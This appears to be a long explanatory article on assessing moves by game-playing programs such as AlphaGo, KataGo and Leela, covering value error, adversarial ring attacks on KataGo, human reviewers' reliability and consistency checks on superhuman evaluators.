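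Go players reached a similar view. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, one player argued that L10 would have been much harder for Lee to answer than AlphaGo's K10. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells Go analysis, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. If these judgements are right, move 79 turned a win into a loss, a regret of 2. That is probably what happened, but the evidence is human analysis and newer programs' estimates, and nobody knows the position's exact value.

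In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) described a similar puzzle in the fifth game, where one of AlphaGo's early moves looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but the win doesn't establish whether the move was a mistake.

### Value error and regret

An agent can choose good moves even when its value estimates are wrong, so Boige and colleagues measured value error and move quality separately. For value error, they averaged |V*(s) − V(s)| over a set of test positions. For move quality, they averaged the regret of the agent's chosen moves over the same positions.

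Even an agent with smaller errors can choose worse moves. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, one that wins and nine that draw, and two networks rate them as follows:

| | Winning move | One of the draws | Each of the other eight draws | Average error | Regret of the highest-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

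Network 1 rates every move 0.3 too low. This bias doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the differences between the ratings. Even if one move ended the game immediately and so was rated at its exact result, a bias smaller than 1 wouldn't cause a mistake, because the true values of better and worse moves differ by at least 1.

A constant bias in a network's value estimates can distort the comparison between moves when the search looks more than one move ahead. Suppose the network rates every position slightly too high for the player to move. Its estimates then favour the opponent in positions one move ahead and the agent in positions two moves ahead. Monte Carlo tree search averages estimates from different depths, so the bias can affect some moves more than others.

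Boige and colleagues tested 3,000 Connect Four positions, half from random play and half from nearly optimal play, and 445 positions from 7×7 Hex. They trained AVI 20 times on each game, and AlphaZero five times at each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 simulations per move. Both methods received the same amount of training data. The AVI agent looked only one move ahead and played whatever its network rated highest.

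| | Connect Four | Hex 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| AVI's value error | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| AVI's regret | Close to the best AlphaZero agents | Lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| AVI's average score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations (1 = win, −1 = loss) | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, AVI against AlphaZero | At most 7 against 512 | At most 49 against 512 |

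In Connect Four, AVI had more accurate values than AlphaZero but narrowly lost the matches, because AlphaZero's search made up for its worse values. In both games and at every search budget, replacing AlphaZero's values with AVI's, while keeping AlphaZero's search and policy, reduced the number of matches against the exact solver in which the agent made mistakes.

The same trade-off appeared in artificial game trees built so that their true values were known. AVI again had the lower value error, but its advantage in move quality was smaller in deep, narrow trees, because AlphaZero's search could compensate for its less accurate values. In Othello and 9×9 Go, where the agents could be compared only through matches, the one-move-ahead agent lost to MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program using 200 simulations per move. However, MiniZero became stronger when AVI's values replaced its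 own. These games are all fairly small, and the researchers did not test chess or full-size Go.

So an agent's strong play doesn't reliably mean that its value estimate for a move is right. We can see this position by position in an even smaller game.

### Good tic-tac-toe with bad values

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every position. The agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent. The researchers then compared its value estimate in every legal position with the true value.

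Many estimates were badly wrong. The researchers squared each error and found one cluster above 1 and another above 3.5. Because estimates range from −1 to 1, a squared error above 1 means that the network favoured the losing side, and one above 3.5 means that it did so with an estimate beyond 0.87 in magnitude. The errors were largest in positions that occurred rarely or never in training.

The agent could still play perfectly because a good player never reaches most of the positions with bad estimates, and because the game is so short that the search can often reach the end and use the real result. But anyone who judges a move in one of those positions by the network's estimate alone is still relying on a bad estimate.

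Grupen and colleagues show a position in which the policy picks the winning move while the value estimate predicts a loss. They call such contradictions policy–value misalignment. AlphaZero's training penalises errors in the policy and in the value estimate, but not disagreement between the two.

To measure the disagreement, the researchers convert the values of the positions after each move into a second policy. If v_a is the estimate after move a, from the view of the player choosing, then

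π_v(a) = e^(v_a) / (sum of e^(v_b) over all legal moves b)

misalignment = sum over moves of π_p(a) × ln(π_p(a) / π_v(a))

where π_p is AlphaZero's usual policy after its search. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are two moves and the network values them at +1 and −1. Then π_v gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the usual policy gives them 95% and 5%, the misalignment is only 0.03. If it gives them 5% and 95%, the misalignment is 1.83.

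An agent can have a high misalignment score even when its values and its move are correct. For example, suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, and the agent values them all correctly and always plays the winning one. π_v gives that move only 48% because the formula spreads probability widely, so the misalignment is 0.73. The measure is more useful for comparing agents on the same positions than for judging one move.

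If a policy strongly favours a move that the value estimate rates as losing, and the value estimate rates another move as winning, either the policy or the value estimate is wrong, or both are. In the tic-tac-toe example, the policy was right and the value estimate was wrong. The policy's slight preference was also right in Leela's d4 position. But the policy isn't always right, since it gave 97.4% to a losing move in the Nim position described earlier.

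Grupen and colleagues also reduced the problem by changing how their agent trained. The agent sometimes chose moves by value instead of by the usual policy, and it also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-reversed positions where its estimates were least consistent. Across tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, these changes cut misalignment by up to 76% and average value error by up to 55%.

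### Why the highest rating tends to be too high

An agent that plays the highest-rated move is more likely to pick an overrated one. Suppose two moves are both worth exactly 0, and the network's rating of each is off by 0.2, up or down with equal probability and independently of the other. Each rating is right on average. But the higher of the two is +0.2 unless both errors go down, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is

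0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1

With ten such moves, the highest rating is almost always +0.2. Choosing the move with that rating does no harm, since the moves are equally good, but its rating is too high. Later estimates of the resulting positions will tend to be lower even if the agent made no mistake. A small drop after a surprising move is therefore weak evidence that the move was a mistake.

This bias can grow during training if the targets come from successor estimates. AVI uses the highest estimate as its target, and the inflated result is later used to compute targets for earlier positions. With only one decision-maker, the overestimates can keep adding up. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may prevent this, because an estimate that is too high for one player is too low for the other.

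A simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose that taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step. With one decision-maker, the new bias is 0.1 plus the old one. With two players, it is 0.1 minus the old one, because the sign reverses when the turn passes:

| Steps back from the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with one decision-maker | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bias with two alternating players | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

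The cancellation depends on both players having similar choices. If one player always has ten moves and the other always has a single forced reply, taking the maximum adds about 0.2 in the first player's favour each time and nothing in the second's. The bias then grows much as it would with one decision-maker.

Boige and colleagues present this idea as a hypothesis. Their AVI runs in Connect Four and Hex were all stable, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but they did not isolate the cause. AlphaZero's training targets are final results and involve no maximum over estimates, so this bias can't build up in them, though its move choice can still favour overrated moves.

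### Confident defeats

KataGo normally plays very well, but trained opponents can beat it even in games where it estimates that it is almost certain to win. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

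The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, although it loses to human amateurs.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. If estimates above 99% had been accurate for these games, the adversary would have won fewer than one in a hundred. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss.

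Those readings were wrong about the result, but some may have been right about who would win with perfect play. The adversary plays so badly otherwise that KataGo could probably have won from many of the earlier positions. Closer to the capture, KataGo presumably reached a point where it could no longer win but its estimated chance of winning was still very high. Nobody can locate that point exactly in any of these games, because full-size Go has no exact solver.

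The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. They came from games against KataGo, so they predicted results between the two programs actually playing. KataGo's estimates came from games against copies of itself, which probably contained few such rings. It predicted the results of ordinary self-play games much better, so the defeats are not evidence that its estimates are usually wrong.

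### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

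In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, an early comment by KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, suggests why the improvement was incomplete. He wrote that a retrained network evaluated positions shortly before the capture much more accurately. An attacker could still win, however, by making the capture inevitable much earlier. The corrected values would have to spread backward from the final positions through successive networks, which takes many rounds of training.

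Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on hand-written positions. Another alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The researchers also built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does. They trained new adversaries against each, and all the attacks in this table captured a ring:

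| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, network from December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, network from May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already met, and they made new ones harder to find. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. But none of the defences stopped all new attacks. The variations look minor to a human, and KataGo's developer described two of the newer attacks, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, as still attacks on cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues also found one different attack, in which KataGo needlessly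 gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits.

KataGo has changed considerably since those tests. Its project log lists strong new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a new transformer-based design misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither source reports that the ring weakness is gone. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was much weaker than KataGo, so its losses don't prove that KataGo's transformers have the same weakness, but they show that switching to a transformer doesn't by itself remove it.

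There seems to be no published test of the 2025 and 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether they are still exploitable. For now, a 99% win estimate from KataGo is less trustworthy in a position with a large ring of stones than in an ordinary game.

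## Judging by human intuition

The rings that KataGo loses are easy for a strong human player to see, which is a reason to let people check a program's moves. But "human judgement" of a move can mean several things:

- how likely a person would be to play the move
- how good an expert thinks the move is
- whether an expert can explain the move

Human intuition about a move can mean an expert's opinion of its quality, whether people would play it, or whether experts can explain it. Only the first is a claim about whether the move was a mistake. People may avoid a good move because nobody taught it to them, and experts can often explain a bad one fluently. Accounts of AlphaGo's most famous move tend not to distinguish between these judgments.

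### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had Black and played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone to limit that stone's growth towards the centre. Players normally do this close to the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth line. The natural reply, Q10, would have extended White's position along the fourth line, and players are conventionally taught that this gives away too much territory. Lee thought for an unusually long time and played P11 instead, because he felt he had to defend the area to the north, according to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*.

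Google Arts & Culture recounts that one match commentator double-checked his screens after Move 37 in case there had been an error. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then didn't understand the move, then called it known to be bad, and finally accepted it. The position was the same throughout. Their first verdict came from a rule of thumb that had worked well in games between humans, and they had no stronger player to correct them.

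### What "1 in 10,000" measured

Google reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, told Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. Neither Google nor Fan names the network that produced it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaGo first learned a model of plausible moves from the games of human experts, so the figure is presumably that model's prediction. It can't be a count, because nobody had watched 10,000 people play from that position.

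With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty. Someone choosing at random would have had a 1 in 325 chance of picking AlphaGo's move, about thirty times the probability the model gave for a human playing it. Most of the empty points would have been terrible moves, and the model presumably gave many of them tiny probabilities too, so a low probability doesn't show whether a move is brilliant or silly.

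The figure of 1 in 10,000 is evidence only that a move is original. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game received the same figure and won the game, but Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, became convinced on review that the move didn't work, according to the American Go E-Journal. Hassabis told Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it is also effective.

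### Was move 37 the best move?

Hassabis calls move 37 decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. But both players chose those hundred moves with the stone already on the board, so it isn't surprising that the later fighting involved it. AlphaGo's win doesn't show whether the move was a mistake either, because a later mistake by Lee could have cancelled one by AlphaGo.

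An Younggil, a professional Go player, said that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame, according to The Daily Omnivore's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2024). *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites expert commentary that Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move "did not win the game". Lee played the last quarter in one-minute periods and seemed to make mistakes for lack of time. But AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in that phase, and no other program in 2016 was strong enough to settle the disagreement.

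AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have played the same shoulder hit as move 37 after first making another exchange (a move and its reply). This is better evidence than the result of the game, because KataGo learned from its own games. But AI Sensei doesn't give the network, the number of visits or the estimated chance of winning, and KataGo has had much stronger networks since. No published engine analysis of move 37 seems to state its settings. Even a careful analysis would probably rate several moves almost equally, and calling one of them "best" would then mean little. Move 37 was very probably a good move, but nobody has shown that it was the only good one.

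### The dead stones in game 5

Accounts of the apparent early mistake in the fifth game are even less settled. During the game, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" because it didn't know a known tesuji, a clever local tactic. *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* (Deep Learning Sky's the Limit, 2016) identifies the tactic as the tombstone squeeze, in which a player sacrifices two stones and then a third to leave the enemy group short of liberties (the empty points next to it). In a comment published by Hassabis, Redmond placed the apparent mistake at move 48. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that at the press conference Hassabis attributed the verdict to the commentators.

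*Game 5* (Fan, 2016), part of DeepMind's official commentary published months later, covers the fight that began around move 48. AlphaGo, playing White, could have connected its stones at move 58, which would have put Black in serious trouble. Instead it exchanged 58 for 59, and its group died. Fan calls this choice foolish from the perspective of a human looking for the best move. Yet when he studied the program's data, he found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed.

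Fan thinks the dead stones may have been a sacrifice with a purpose. White's next move, 60, was very large, and Black could have refuted it earlier, but the exchanges on the left removed that refutation. AlphaGo's estimate of White's winning chances rose from 56% at move 26 to over 70% by about move 68, once White had taken its profit at the bottom. Robert Jasiek, a Go author, counted the position after the sacrifice, also found White at least slightly ahead, and called the strategy superb.

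So the sequence may have lost points without lowering AlphaGo's chance of winning. Fan concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. His figures are AlphaGo's own estimates, and two days earlier AlphaGo had put its chance of winning at about 70% in the game that became its only loss. Jasiek's count doesn't depend on AlphaGo's network, but it is one person's judgement. No one seems to have published a later engine's analysis of the sequence, so the commentators' accusation remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

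The capture may have misled Lee too. About twenty moves later he retreated to safety, though Fan thinks he would normally have pushed into the centre. Fan blames the retreat on a false sense of superiority after the unexpected gains on the left.

### Strange moves by strong players

The commentators on move 37 nearly condemned a good move because it was strange. Kasparov made the opposite error when he saw superior intelligence in a rook move that Deep Blue had reportedly chosen at random. Anyone who trusts KataGo because it is superhuman risks the same error. In FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team that attacked KataGo, reviews one of its defeats. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9, and he agrees that a human would have had a large advantage there. At move 20 the adversary began to set a trap that a person would easily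 see and avoid, but KataGo didn't react.

Some arithmetic shows how to weigh an expert's objection. Suppose the expert objects to 90% of a player's mistakes and also, wrongly, to 10% of the good moves. How much the objection proves depends on how often the player makes mistakes:

| Player's moves that are mistakes | Mistakes among the moves the expert objects to | Mistakes among the moves the expert accepts |
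|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |

When an expert who is used to reviewing amateurs calls an amateur's move a mistake, they will be right about two times in three. That falls to about one time in six when the same expert reviews a player who rarely goes wrong. The objection is then too weak to establish that the move was a mistake, but it is still evidence, since it raises the probability of an error from 2% to 16%.

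These percentages are invented, and they probably overstate how well the expert can judge moves. A program stronger than any human will play more good moves that look bad, and some of its mistakes will be too subtle for anyone to notice.

### How often chess players blunder

Measuring people's reliability requires positions with known answers. Anderson and colleagues used chess endings with at most six pieces, which tablebases cover. They use "blunder" to mean a mistake in the game-theoretic sense. Their positions came from about 200 million games between amateurs on an internet server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They left out positions in which no blunder was possible and counted a position only once per game, which left 24.6 million decisions by the amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in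 which each side had three minutes in total.

The difficulty of the position mattered most. The researchers measured it by the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. They then imagined a player who is c times as likely to pick any given good move as any given blunder. Such a player blunders with probability

γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This simple curve fits the data roughly, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. It gives these blunder rates:

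| Legal moves that are blunders | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The blunder rate fell smoothly as players' ratings rose, then flattened out at the top. But an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential, the share of available moves that are blunders, changed the rate more than a difference of 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

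Anderson and colleagues also found common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In their examples the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so the stronger players can't have been gambling for a better result. The higher-rated player is therefore not always the better judge of a particular position.

The blunder rate was almost flat until players had about ten seconds left, then rose steeply. Players blundered more on the moves they thought about longest, even when the researchers compared identical positions. This is probably because players often take a long time when they don't know what to do, not because the extra thought causes blunders.

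To compare these influences, the researchers tried to predict which decisions were blunders in a set where half were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were 75% accurate using only features of the position, 55% using only ratings and 53% using only the remaining time. Adding ratings or time to the position features didn't improve accuracy. Ratings and time did help when the researchers compared decisions in exactly the same position, where using ratings gave 62% accuracy and adding time raised it to 63%.

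All of this concerns people choosing their own moves, often with seconds left, so it is at best indirect evidence about people reviewing someone else's. A reviewer has more time, can try out continuations and knows which move is in dispute. But a reviewer often also knows who won, which can make the loser's moves look worse than they were.

Anderson and colleagues came somewhat closer to reviewing with an online quiz. For each question, participants saw two endgame positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and chose the one in which they thought White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers, of which 69% were right. The researchers' model reached 79%, but it used the tablebase to count the blunders available. Because participants had to predict an error rather than judge a move they had seen, the results show only that chess players have a fair but limited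 sense of where mistakes are likely.

### Reviewers who disagree

Ikeda, Viennot and Sato (2016) studied how people review Go games in *Detection and Labeling of Bad Moves for Coaching Go*. Eight intermediate players played handicap games on a 13×13 board against the researchers' program Nomitan, and three strong amateurs marked the players' bad moves. All three reviewed the same 244 moves from six of the games, so the researchers could compare their choices.

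Ikeda and colleagues summarise the agreement between reviewers as around 50%, but their detailed figures are lower. Reviewer A marked 37 moves as bad and reviewer B marked 40, but they shared only 13. If they had picked at random, they would have shared about six. A standard measure of overlap divides twice the number of shared moves by the combined length of the two lists. It is 0.34 for this pair and averages 0.44 over all three pairs.

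Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The reviewers were told to choose about five to ten moves per game, so two people who agreed that the same twelve moves were weak could still list different ones. They were also choosing moves worth correcting in a lesson. Teachers often point out bad shape, a clumsy local arrangement of stones, even if it lowers the chance of winning by only a percentage point or two, and they tend to skip errors in games that are already lost.

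A professional then graded the reviewers' lists without knowing who had made them. The averages ranged only from 80.8 to 81.7 out of 100, although marks for single games ranged from 60 to 90. Lists with so little in common received similar average marks, so the reviewers probably disagreed more about which moves to mention than about how good the moves were. The study therefore suggests that one expert's list will leave out many moves that another would object to, but it is only weak evidence that experts can't recognise a mistake.

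Even when reviewers agreed that a move was bad, they could disagree about why. Ikeda and colleagues sorted the reasons into five groups, such as bad shape, small gain and misreading the tactics. On moves that at least two reviewers had marked, the agreement score for the reason averaged only 0.48.

### How AlphaGo changed the experts

Expert opinion also changes over time. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* gives the example of the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner near the start of the game. Players had long rejected it because the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges and kept the corner unsettled, and at least one professional soon tried this in an official game. A reviewer in 2015 would probably have marked the invasion as a mistake, while a later one might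 well approve of it, even though its exact value had not changed.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for changes in what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when one move can affect many unsettled groups and areas at once. To estimate it, they added a stone at a random point, recorded how KataGo's predictions of who would own each part of the board shifted, and repeated this many times. They treated parts of the board as linked if the predictions for them kept shifting together.

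Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level. It is now close to the tension in games by Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, around the time of the first good programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Professionals now train with programs, but the timing alone doesn't prove that programs caused the rise.

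Higher tension doesn't mean better moves. Random play produced the highest tension for most of the game, and human error rates rose as fights accumulated in the middlegame. For move quality, Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research in which exposure to programs was associated with better and more novel moves, but also with play narrowing to fewer patterns.

Professionals who train with programs may judge a surprising move better than their predecessors did, but their judgments are less independent of the programs'. If a player learned from KataGo that a certain invasion is good, the player's approval adds little evidence beyond KataGo's evaluation. The same problem arises when Stockfish agrees with Leela, because Stockfish's networks have been trained on Leela's data.

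### What people can add

People are still useful when a program overlooks something that follows almost directly from the rules. In Go, a group with no liberties comes off the board, and anyone who knows this can count how many liberties a large ring of stones has left. A reviewer who looks at the right stones can notice that the ring is in danger without being stronger than KataGo.

Human objections can also help decide which moves to search for longer. With the invented figures above, an expert reviewing the stronger player objects to about 12% of the moves, and these include 90% of the mistakes. Most of the objections are wrong, but an engine can check them using computing time that would otherwise be spread over every move. This depends on the expert catching most mistakes, and the short lists in the Japanese study are a reason to ask more than one person.

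An explanation is useful when someone can test it. "The shape is bad" is hard to check, but Fan says specifically that White's move 60 in the fifth game worked because the group on the left had already died, and would have failed earlier. An analyst can search the position after move 60 with the move played before the group died and again with it played afterwards. If the move works equally well both times, sacrificing the group needs a different explanation or was a mistake.

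## Finding contradictions when the right move is unknown

Anyone can test Fan's explanation of move 60 without knowing the value of either position, because the test only compares the two. Comparing positions can also expose errors in a program's evaluations. If you swap the colours in a chess position and flip the board, the player to move faces the same problem. If a program evaluates one version as winning and the other as drawn, it has made an error, even if nobody can say which evaluation is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, based a general method on this observation for evaluating programs that no available judge can match.

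Let x₁, …, xₙ be positions with unknown true values y₁, …, yₙ, and let f be the program's evaluation. A consistency rule consists of a relation P between positions, which a person can verify, and a relation Q that must then hold between their true values. For example, P could be "x₂ is x₁ with the colours swapped", and Q would be "y₁ = y₂". The program is consistent with the rule if, for all positions,

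P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Suppose P holds for some positions but the program's evaluations of them violate Q. The true values satisfy Q whenever P holds, so this single violation proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong. Passing any number of such tests would not prove that the evaluations are right.

### Four checks for chess

Fluri and colleagues applied four rules to chess programs. As in the first section, V*(s) is the value to the player whose turn it is.

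- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, V*(s) is the largest of a single number. So V*(s) = −V*(s′), where s′ is the position after that move.
- **Rotation or reflection.** Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move the same way in every direction. In a position without pawns or castling rights, turning or reflecting the board therefore changes nothing. A square board has seven such transformations. Pawns break the rule because they only move forward, and castling breaks it because the king and rook must stand on particular squares.
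- **Swapping the sides.** White gets Black's arrangement and Black gets White's, the castling rights change hands, and the other colour is to move. This works in any position because the rules treat the two colours alike.
- **Recommended move.** An optimal move gives nothing away, so the position after it is worth −V*(s) to the opponent. This rule holds only if the recommended move really is optimal.

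### What the checks found in Leela

The researchers tested Leela 0.29 with 400 simulations per position. Its evaluations run from −1 to 1. Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions each, taken from master-level games. Such games rarely reach positions without pawns, so for rotations and reflections the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones with eight pieces, and recorded the largest difference that any transformation produced. These are the shares of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each threshold:

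| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Swapping the sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions. The rows aren't directly comparable, because in the first row the positions are artificial and Leela has several chances to fail in each one.

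The most striking failure comes from a master-level game in which Leela recommended the rook move Re8 for Black. It put Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and 0% after it. Leela evaluates a position by its rating of the best move, so both figures estimate Black's chances after Re8, and they can't both be right. According to Fluri and colleagues, Re8 lets White force mate, which supports the second figure. They call the move a blunder, but it is a mistake in the game-theoretic sense only if Black had a better move, which the contradiction alone doesn't establish.

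Using eight times more search, 3,200 simulations instead of 400, made failures of the recommended-move check only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on how large a gap counted as a failure. The decline was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, making gaps above 0.05 ten times rarer would take roughly 80 times more search, and making gaps above 0.25 ten times rarer would take about 13 times more. The first 400 simulations made a much larger difference. Without search, Leela's network had gaps above 0.5 in 3.2% of positions, about a hundred times the rate with 400 simulations.

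Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started from 1,000 random positions, kept those where rotating the board 180 degrees changed Leela's evaluation most, then combined and altered them to produce the next generation. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of the positions found this way, compared with 0.01% in a random search. Each search covered 50,000 positions, so these rates correspond to about 45 failures and 5 failures, too few to estimate the ninefold increase precisely. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%.

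The genetic algorithm was worse than random search at finding small gaps, with 8.9% above 0.05 compared with 15.0%. This may be because it tested only the half-turn. Its success at finding large gaps suggests that positions similar to a failure are more likely to be failures too. If so, a low average failure rate is poor protection against someone who searches for failures, as KataGo's defeats by trained adversaries also suggest.

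### From a contradiction to a mistake

Suppose a program gives a position 0.7 and its colour-swapped version −0.1, both for the player to move. If the position is won, the second answer is much worse than the first. If it is drawn, the first is worse. If it is lost, both are badly wrong. Whatever the true value y is, the two errors add up to at least the gap between the answers:

|f(x₁) − y| + |f(x₂) − y| ≥ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|

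Here the gap is 0.8, so at least one answer is off by 0.4 or more. Finding out which one requires another standard, such as a forced mate, a tablebase or a much longer search. If the engine's score for the position after a surprising move changes considerably when the colours are swapped, its grade for the move is not yet reliable, and the analyst should search further before calling the move a mistake.

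A wrong evaluation also need not lead to a wrong move, as Boige and colleagues showed by measuring value error and regret separately. When a position has only one legal move, for example, that move has zero regret no matter how wrong Leela's evaluation is. The error can matter only earlier, when the search is selecting a move that could lead to the position.

Small differences after a recommended move can be legitimate. An estimate of 0.6 has to become 1, 0 or −1 by the end of the game. If the player wins 80 half-moves later, the estimate must rise by 0.4, or 0.005 per half-move on average. Fluri and colleagues put these unavoidable changes at around 1/N with N half-moves left, and don't count them as failures. In most middlegames, 1/N is below the smallest threshold in the table, but the changes won't be spread evenly, so some gaps just above 0.05 may be harmless.

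Passing the checks proves very little. A function that scores every position as a draw passes all four, even though it encodes nothing about chess, because it gives 0 before and after every move and 0 for every rotated or colour-swapped board. A program can also pass one check by design. If it always turns the board so that the player to move sits at the bottom and treats that player's pieces as White's, swapping the sides can't affect its answer, however badly it plays.

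Equally strong programs can also contradict themselves at different rates. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with a neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation. The neural version used 81,000 nodes per search and the hand-written version 4.1 million, which made each about as strong as Leela with 400 simulations. After recommended moves, the neural version had gaps above 0.5 in 1.1% of positions and the hand-written version in 0.2%. With 81,000 nodes, the hand-written version was much weaker and its rate rose to 1.2%. The longer search therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two versions. These rates can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish scores nearly certain wins and losses as 1 and −1, which widens the gaps.

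### The same method in software testing

Programmers often face the same problem, since they may not know what a complicated program should output. They can still check whether its outputs relate to each other as they should. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can run a program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, and if the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. This is called metamorphic testing, and the idea goes back to a 1998 paper by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. *Metamorphic Testing*, by Segura, Towey and colleagues, introduces it under the heading "testing the untestable".

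Researchers disagree about whether a violation in a chess engine counts as a bug. In a 2025 replication, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated earlier tests of Stockfish 15 and also found that, when searching ten half-moves deep, it often scored equivalent positions differently. When they swapped the colours, about 10% of positions failed even the loosest test, which allowed a difference of up to a pawn.

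However, the test set included many random positions and puzzles. The failure rate on that loosest test was close to 1% for the set's positions from real games. Differences above 30 centipawns almost disappeared for 21,000 positions from Lichess games searched to depth 20. The researchers also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every position the contradictions stopped beyond some depth.

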